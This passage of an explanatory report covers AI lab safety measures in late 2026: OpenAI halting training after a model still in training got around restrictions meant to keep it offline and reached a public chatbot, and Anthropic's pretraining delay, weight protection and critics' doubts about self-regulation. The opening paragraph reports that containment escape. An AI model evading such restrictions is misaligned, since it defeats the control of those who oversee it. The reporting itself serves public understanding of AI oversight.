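The decision also concerned only the model's release. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, but a model can be dangerous before its release. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its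 most powerful models until it had added precautions.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

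This precaution comes earlier than OpenAI's, before the new model exists, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, decides for itself when it has done enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger accepts that Anthropic did delay, because it had told investors in October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law may protect outsiders from a false claim about the delay more than any AI safety law does.

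Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because it is a large part of a typical lead over competitors. Both can be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still give the rest of the world little extra time.

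Neither figure measures what Anthropic mainly hoped to gain. The company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. If their work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the risk considerably even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Outsiders could judge whether the work had succeeded only if Anthropic published the standard it was aiming for and the evidence that it had met it.

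Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. This commitment sounds smaller but might delay progress more. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept to it throughout a period of very fast progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is a promise to keep risk at a safe level, as judged by the company itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would know if he were wrong. Thezvi also warns that companies could write risk reports that satisfy a legal requirement without revealing much, and asks who will audit them. Amodei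 accepts part of this criticism, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".
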